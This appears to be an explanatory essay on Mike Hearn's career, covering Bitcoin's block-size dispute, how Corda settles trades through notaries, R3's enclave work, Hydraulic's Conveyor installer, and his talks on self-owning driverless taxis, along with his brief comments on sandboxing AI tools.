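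Replace-by-fee lets a payer mark a payment as changeable until a miner puts it in a block, so that the payer can rescue a stuck payment by raising its fee. Hearn worried that a customer could pay in a shop, leave with the goods, and then issue a second version of the payment that sends the same coins back to the customer. Miners would prefer the second version because it carries a higher fee.

Core's developers replied that a payment not yet in a block had never been safe, and that a shop could see the mark and decide to wait. Hearn thought they did not understand risk management. A shop can tolerate occasional fraud on small sales, as it does with cards, but not a button that makes fraud easy. He had the better argument about shops, although in 2016 the mark gave them a way to protect themselves.

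#### The job at R3

Critics also pointed to Hearn's new job at R3, which was building ledgers for banks. One LWN reader complained that he "went to work for Big Finance immediately after publishing his ragequit". Hearn replied that nobody had asked or paid him to write the essay and that he could not profit from it, according to Coinspeaker's *'I Wasn't Asked to Write, or Paid to'* (2016). Bad news about Bitcoin could plausibly have helped R3, but Hearn did not invent his complaints for his new employer. He had asked Nakamoto about the limit in 2010 and criticised Core's small team in early 2014.

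### What happened after he left

Hearn's clearest mistake was about Bitcoin's price. He wrote that the long-term trend "should probably be downwards". Bitcoin traded at about $400 that day, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Mike Hearn declares 'Bitcoin has failed' and sells all his coins* (2016). It reached $126,210 on 6 October 2025, according to *Bitcoin trading to its lowest since 2024* (2026). By 5 December 2026 it had fallen by two thirds, touching $40,906.74, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Even that low is about a hundred times the price when he left, though a high price doesn't make Bitcoin a good way to pay for things.

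Most miners held back from the SegWit upgrade for months. Some users then announced that from 1 August 2017 their nodes would reject blocks from miners who did not support it. Many large companies and miners, meanwhile, agreed to adopt SegWit along with a doubling of the block size. SegWit took effect that August, but the organisers of the doubling called it off in November for lack of wider support, although miners with most of the computing power had backed it. Miners had stood in the way of larger blocks in 2015, but in 2017 they wanted them and could not get them. These events fit Nybble41's view of who holds power better than Hearn's.

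Supporters of large blocks split from Bitcoin on 1 August 2017 and started Bitcoin Cash with an eight-megabyte block limit. Everyone who held bitcoins got the same number of coins on the new chain, so people could choose between the two policies, much as Hearn had wanted. In 2025 a Bitcoin Cash coin was worth about 0.5% of a bitcoin. The comparison is imperfect because the small-block side kept the Bitcoin name and most of the existing businesses, but the price gives little sign of a hidden majority for large blocks.

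**Capacity and fees.** The network did not collapse. The block cap is still four million weight units (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin's Block-Weight Cap Makes Transaction Fees Key to Confirmation*, 2026), so the change Hearn thought might last months has lasted nine years, partly because high fees drove people away. The average fee passed $50 in December 2017 and briefly exceeded $100 in April 2024.

Fees are currently low. In November 2026 a block with 11,255 payments, the second-highest number ever, earned its miner about $180 in fees, according to *比特幣史上第二多交易區塊出爐* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. That is under two cents per payment, but many of the payments were tiny and made at unusually low rates. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) is a better guide, and it put fees at less than 1% of miners' rewards in late November. At early November's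 price, that is at most about $2,400 a block, or 80 cents per payment if a block holds 3,000. Hearn's description of fees as "wildly unpredictable" has held up better than his description of them as "high and rising fast". Low fees are also awkward for the small-block side, because the reward in new coins will halve again around April 2028, leaving miners more reliant on fees.

Hearn was mostly right about everyday payments. The games shop Steam stopped taking bitcoins in December 2017, when fees had approached $20. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and stopped requiring businesses to accept it in 2025. Since October 2024, Bitcoin Core has by default let payers replace any payment that is not yet in a block, even one not marked as replaceable, so shops can no longer use the mark to tell which payments might be replaced. Small payments can instead use the Lightning Network, in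 which two people lock up coins on the chain, exchange signed updates to their balances, and record only the final result. In 2016 Hearn dismissed this kind of second system as vague and not yet built. It now works and allows fast payments, but it has not made Bitcoin a common way to shop.

Hearn's fear of a chain stuck behind the Great Firewall is out of date, because China banned mining in 2021 and much of the industry moved, with many miners going to the United States. But mining is still concentrated. In 2025 two pools, the American Foundry USA and the Chinese-owned AntPool, together found close to half of all blocks. This is less alarming than two owners having half the machines, because a pool's members can leave if they dislike its decisions, but they could also leave in 2016.

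**Governance.** Bitcoin's governance drew criticism again when its price fell in December 2026. The fall followed calls from the US National Security Agency and large technology companies for faster encryption upgrades because of advances in AI, although the agency and two other government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also cited expectations of higher interest rates. Bitcoin will need new kinds of signature, and its last upgrade, five years ago, took three years, as Inquisitr noted. Geoff Kendrick of Standard Chartered blamed decentralised governance, which he said makes coordination harder than on most other blockchains. Hearn had complained that a handful of people controlled Bitcoin, whereas Kendrick's concern is that nobody can direct it. The events of 2017 fit Kendrick's argument better,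 but Hearn was right that Bitcoin had no reliable way to settle a dispute about its rules.

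## What did he do after Bitcoin, and how did he come to write about AI?

Hearn spent about five years at R3 building Corda, a ledger for banks and other businesses, and then founded Hydraulic, which makes a tool for distributing desktop programs. He had been giving talks about machines that run themselves since 2013. How he came to write about AI is unclear, because no AI essay of his has a confirmed title, date and argument.

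R3 began in September 2015 as a group of nine banks that wanted to learn which parts of Bitcoin's technology they could use. CoinDesk's *Former Bitcoin Developer Mike Hearn Steps Down From Enterprise Blockchain Firm R3* (2021) says he joined that year, but Hearn's own career summary says he worked full time on Bitcoin until about January 2016. If CoinDesk is right, he already worked for R3 when he published his departure essay, which somewhat strengthens his critics' complaint about a conflict of interest.

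### One trade on Corda

When one bank sells a bond to another, each normally records the sale in its own database, and staff later resolve any differences. Corda gives both banks the same record. Hearn and three colleagues, including R3's chief technology officer Richard Gendal Brown, outlined the idea in *Corda: An Introduction* in August 2016. Hearn wrote the technical white paper, *Corda: A distributed ledger*, that November, and R3 open-sourced the code at the end of the month.

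Corda calls each record a state. Nobody edits a state. A transaction retires old states and creates new ones, much as a Bitcoin payment uses up coins and creates others. Suppose Bank A sells a bond to Bank B for £9.8 million, and B holds a state worth £10 million in cash, which is really a claim on whoever issued it. The trade goes like this:

1. The banks' computers contact each other directly and draft a single transaction. It retires A's bond and B's £10 million. It creates a bond owned by B, £9.8 million owned by A, and £0.2 million in change for B.
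2. Both computers run the contract code for each kind of state. The cash code checks that the money going in equals the money coming out, and that B, the owner, is among the signers. The bond code checks that only the bond's owner has changed and that A is among the signers. If either check fails, the whole transaction is invalid.
3. Each bank checks where the other's asset came from. A's computer asks for the transaction that created B's cash, then the one before that, and so on back to the original issue, and runs the contract code on every one.
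4. Both banks sign.
5. A service called a notary looks up the old bond and the old cash in its list of used states. If neither is there, the notary adds them and signs. If B has already spent the same £10 million with Bank C, the notary refuses.
6. The banks store the finished transaction. The bond and the cash change hands together, so neither bank can pay and get nothing back.

Corda sends this trade to the two banks and sends the notary whatever parts it needs, whereas Bitcoin would send the trade to every full node. Corda has no miners, no coin of its own and no blocks, although Hearn calls it an "enterprise blockchain platform" in his Hacker News profile (mike_hearn). Trades between unrelated banks don't compete for space as Bitcoin payments do, and a network can add notaries if one becomes too busy. This removes the cause of the block size dispute, but only because Corda's users give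 up something Bitcoin's users wanted.

In exchange, they depend on the notary. A dishonest notary could sign both of B's transactions, leaving A and C each with a claim to the same money. Several organisations can run a notary together to reduce this risk. The usual methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest members require four members to tolerate one dishonest member and seven to tolerate two. Banks can also sue a notary, since everyone on a Corda network has a verified identity. The design relies on courts in other ways too. For example, the parties can attach a legal document to the contract code in case the two need to be interpreted together.

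### Who sees the trade

A notary can read the whole transaction and run the contract code, which reveals to it what B paid for the bond. Or it can receive little more than the identifiers of the states to retire, with Merkle branches (the same short proofs that bitcoinj used on phones) to show that those identifiers belong to the transaction the banks signed.

The more private arrangement allows a different attack. Because the notary can't read a transaction, it can't tell whether it is valid. Someone who knows the identifier of B's cash could submit a nonsensical transaction that names it. The notary would mark the cash as used, and B's next payment would fail. The attacker gains no money, and the notary knows who sent the request, so B can pursue the attacker, but that may not help much if B has a payment due that afternoon.

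The history check in step 3 reveals more. If A later pays Bank D with the £9.8 million, D has to check where the money came from, so it receives the transaction in which A sold the bond and can see the price. A long chain of payments exposes many earlier trades in the same way. Corda can replace the owners' names with one-time keys, but the amounts remain visible. An issuer can also take back an old state and issue a new one with no history, but this involves the issuer again. R3 describes Corda as sharing data only with those who need it, which is accurate only if checking other people's past trades counts as a need.

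Hearn's white paper suggested secure enclaves as one way to fix this. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. Bank D's enclave could check the whole history, and D would learn only that it was valid. The other banks need to know what program is inside D's enclave before they send it anything, so the processor signs a hash of the program, and the banks compare it with the hash of the code they have agreed to.

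This work led to Conclave, R3's toolkit for writing programs that run in enclaves on Intel processors, using a feature called SGX. It had uses well beyond Corda. For example, rival banks could pool their customer data to look for fraud without seeing each other's customers. They would have to trust Intel, though, and researchers had already shown in 2018 that an attack called Foreshadow could extract secrets from SGX enclaves. Intel issued fixes, but the flaw was serious because SGX was meant to keep even the computer's owner from seeing inside an enclave.

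Hearn oversaw Conclave's launch and then left his post as lead platform engineer at R3. The company told staff in a memo on 12 February 2021 that he would become a technical adviser to its executive committee and chief executive of his own new company. R3 also wrote that he had long wanted to start new projects, according to CoinDesk. Hearn said he had spent the previous few months arranging the handover.

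### Who used Corda

R3 quickly grew to more than 40 member banks but soon lost some of the biggest. Goldman Sachs and Santander left in late 2016, and JPMorgan left in 2017. R3 still raised $107 million in May 2017, and Corda went into real use, unlike many ledger projects for businesses.

Italy's banking association used Corda for Spunta, a system for reconciling the accounts that banks hold with one another. About 100 banks joined and began reconciling these accounts daily instead of monthly. The Swiss stock exchange operator SIX built its digital exchange on Corda and opened it in 2021. In 2023 the settlement company Euroclear used Corda to issue a €100 million digital bond for the World Bank.

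Other Corda projects closed. B3i, which a group of insurers had set up, became insolvent in 2022, and the trade finance networks Marco Polo and Contour failed the following year. These projects had to persuade competing companies to join something new, while Spunta, SIX and Euroclear each had an established institution in charge that its members already used. The sample is small, but it suggests that a Corda network may need a central institution to run it, and that institution could often give its members an ordinary shared database instead. Corda's advantage is that each bank can check the records for itself, but it is hard to say how much banks value that.

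The market for business blockchains had already cooled by the time Hearn left. CoinDesk's 2021 report described them as stuck in the "trough of disillusionment" and said insiders at IBM, an R3 rival, thought IBM's main blockchain team was nearly gone. In May 2025 R3 announced that it would connect Corda to Solana, a public blockchain, and said its networks supported more than $10 billion in assets. So Corda was still in use nearly a decade after its release, but R3 no longer expected private ledgers to be enough on their own.

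### Hydraulic and Conveyor

Hydraulic's product, Conveyor, tries to do for Windows, macOS and Linux what Hearn's autopackage tried to do for the different Linux distributions. Conveyor takes the program's files and a short configuration file giving details such as its name, icons and download address. According to Hydraulic's launch announcement, it then produces:

- for Windows, a plain zip file and a package in MSIX, Microsoft's own format, which Windows can update even when the program isn't running
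- for macOS, an application that updates itself using Sparkle, a widely used open-source updater
- for Linux, a plain archive and a package for Debian and related distributions, which adds its own update source when the user installs it
- a download page that detects the visitor's operating system and processor

The output is a folder of ordinary files, so any basic web server can host it. Conveyor also handles code signing, which proves who made a program and stops Windows and macOS from warning users against it. Apple adds another step, notarisation, in which the developer sends the program to Apple for an automated check. Conveyor does this without a Mac, because Hydraulic wrote its own version of the packaging and signing tools. A developer can therefore build for all three systems from a single laptop, but still needs to buy certificates to avoid the warnings.

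Hearn had changed his mind about some of the technical choices he made with autopackage. Conveyor uses each system's native package format instead of working around it. For programs written in Java and similar languages, it also bundles every library the program needs, which autopackage avoided doing. Download size matters less now, and automatic updates can deliver security fixes, but only if each developer releases them.

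Conveyor is free for open-source projects, but other developers pay. On an older pricing page, Hydraulic estimated that a day of an American programmer's time costs $560 (eight hours at $35, doubled to cover overheads) and said a standard licence cost less than that. The launch announcement defended charging on the grounds that many free tools for distributing desktop programs were no longer maintained, including the official updater for Electron, a popular way of building desktop programs with web technology.

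Besides better installers, Hearn wanted developers to start thinking about what comes after HTML, the language of web pages. This was the founding belief of his company, Hydraulic, and he had argued for it before the company existed, in a 2017 blog post called *It's time to kill the web*. A web page mixes text with code, so if a site displays a visitor's comment without first disabling any code in it, that code can run in other people's browsers. Hearn thought the web had too many faults of this kind to be worth repairing.

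He gave an economic reason on Hacker News. Posting as mike_hearn in *Biggest pain points for shipping desktop apps?*, he asked other developers what they found hardest. He argued that if Apple or Microsoft adds a useful feature to its operating system, web programs can't use it until browser makers allow it. Because most developers write for the browser, Apple and Microsoft have little reason to add such features. Easier distribution, he said, would let developers use the whole machine. In a launch comment in *Hydraulic Conveyor*, he said the company had built the tool out of frustration with how hard it was to do anything innovative that didn't fit inside the browser.

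One developer, ggeorgovassilis, answered Hearn's question by saying that they never wanted to work on desktop programs again. They wrote that the web had smoothed out the differences between systems, and that only regulation, performance or close integration with other technology could justify what they considered a worse experience for users. That describes a lot of business software fairly well. Browsers also restrict what a program can do to a computer, whereas a traditional desktop program can usually read all the user's files. Hearn's list of possible improvements included signing programs on the developer's behalf if they fit inside a sandbox, which limits a program's access in a similar way.

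Hydraulic's position in 2026 is hard to judge. Pkg Stats' *@hydraulic/conveyor* lists release 21.1.0 of the version of Conveyor on npm, a site that distributes code to JavaScript developers. This suggests that work continued after the launch, but the page doesn't date the release, and a version number doesn't indicate how many customers the company has.

### Machines that own themselves

Hearn's interest in giving machines control over money and infrastructure dates from his years in Bitcoin. At the Turing Festival in Edinburgh in August 2013, he described driverless taxis with no human owner. Each taxi's program would bid for passengers in an online market, collect fares and pay for its own fuel and repairs. It would use bitcoins because a program can't open a bank account but can hold the key to some bitcoins.

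He took the idea further in an interview with the BBC in February 2015. The taxi would hire human programmers to improve its software and try out each update on a random share of its trips before adopting it. Successful taxis would pool their profits to buy another one from a factory, and the new taxi would repay them out of its earnings. If a city had too many taxis, some would drive elsewhere or park and switch themselves off. A taxi that ran out of money would end up as scrap.

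For this to work, the taxi doesn't need much intelligence beyond the ability to drive. It needs rules for spending money and a way to keep its key from people with access to its computer, who could otherwise steal its money. A secure enclave would help protect the key, although there is no evidence that this was why Hearn later worked on enclaves. The lack of an owner is a harder problem, because if the taxi injures someone or a programmer sells it a harmful update, there may be nobody with both the legal responsibility and the power to stop it.

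Four days after releasing Bitcoin XT, Hearn applied similar thinking to politics in *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines* (Hearn, 2015), a talk at The Conference in Malmö, Sweden. According to the organisers' summary, he described a possible future over the next 50 years in which politics keeps getting worse. In this future, some people decide that they can trust only computers to run cars, planes, mobile networks and legal systems, and that the humans in charge of those systems must be removed.

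The summary calls this a scenario, so it shouldn't be taken as his programme for government. XT soon showed one difficulty with the idea. Bitcoin's software applied its rules impartially, but people still had to decide which version to run, and they fought over it.

### What he has written on AI

Hearn describes his blog as a mix of programming, politics and economics, and doesn't list AI as a subject. One of his programming posts, *Modern garbage collection* (2016), is about how programs free memory they no longer need. It argued that Google's Go language had achieved very short pauses by giving up performance elsewhere, and that its method was not new.

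Hearn has commented on current AI systems. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison released a version of his tool LLM that lets a language model run other programs. Willison said on Hacker News that this was a dangerous area and that he had limited his first add-ons to harmless ones, such as one that can read a database but not change it. Hearn agreed that "sandboxing will be crucial" and then discussed macOS.

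This is practical advice about limiting the harm a program can do, whatever its goal. It isn't a view on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Hearn didn't offer one in his 2013 and 2015 talks either, which were about who should own and control machines. The date of his first post on AI, what prompted it and whether anyone published a reply remain undocumented.
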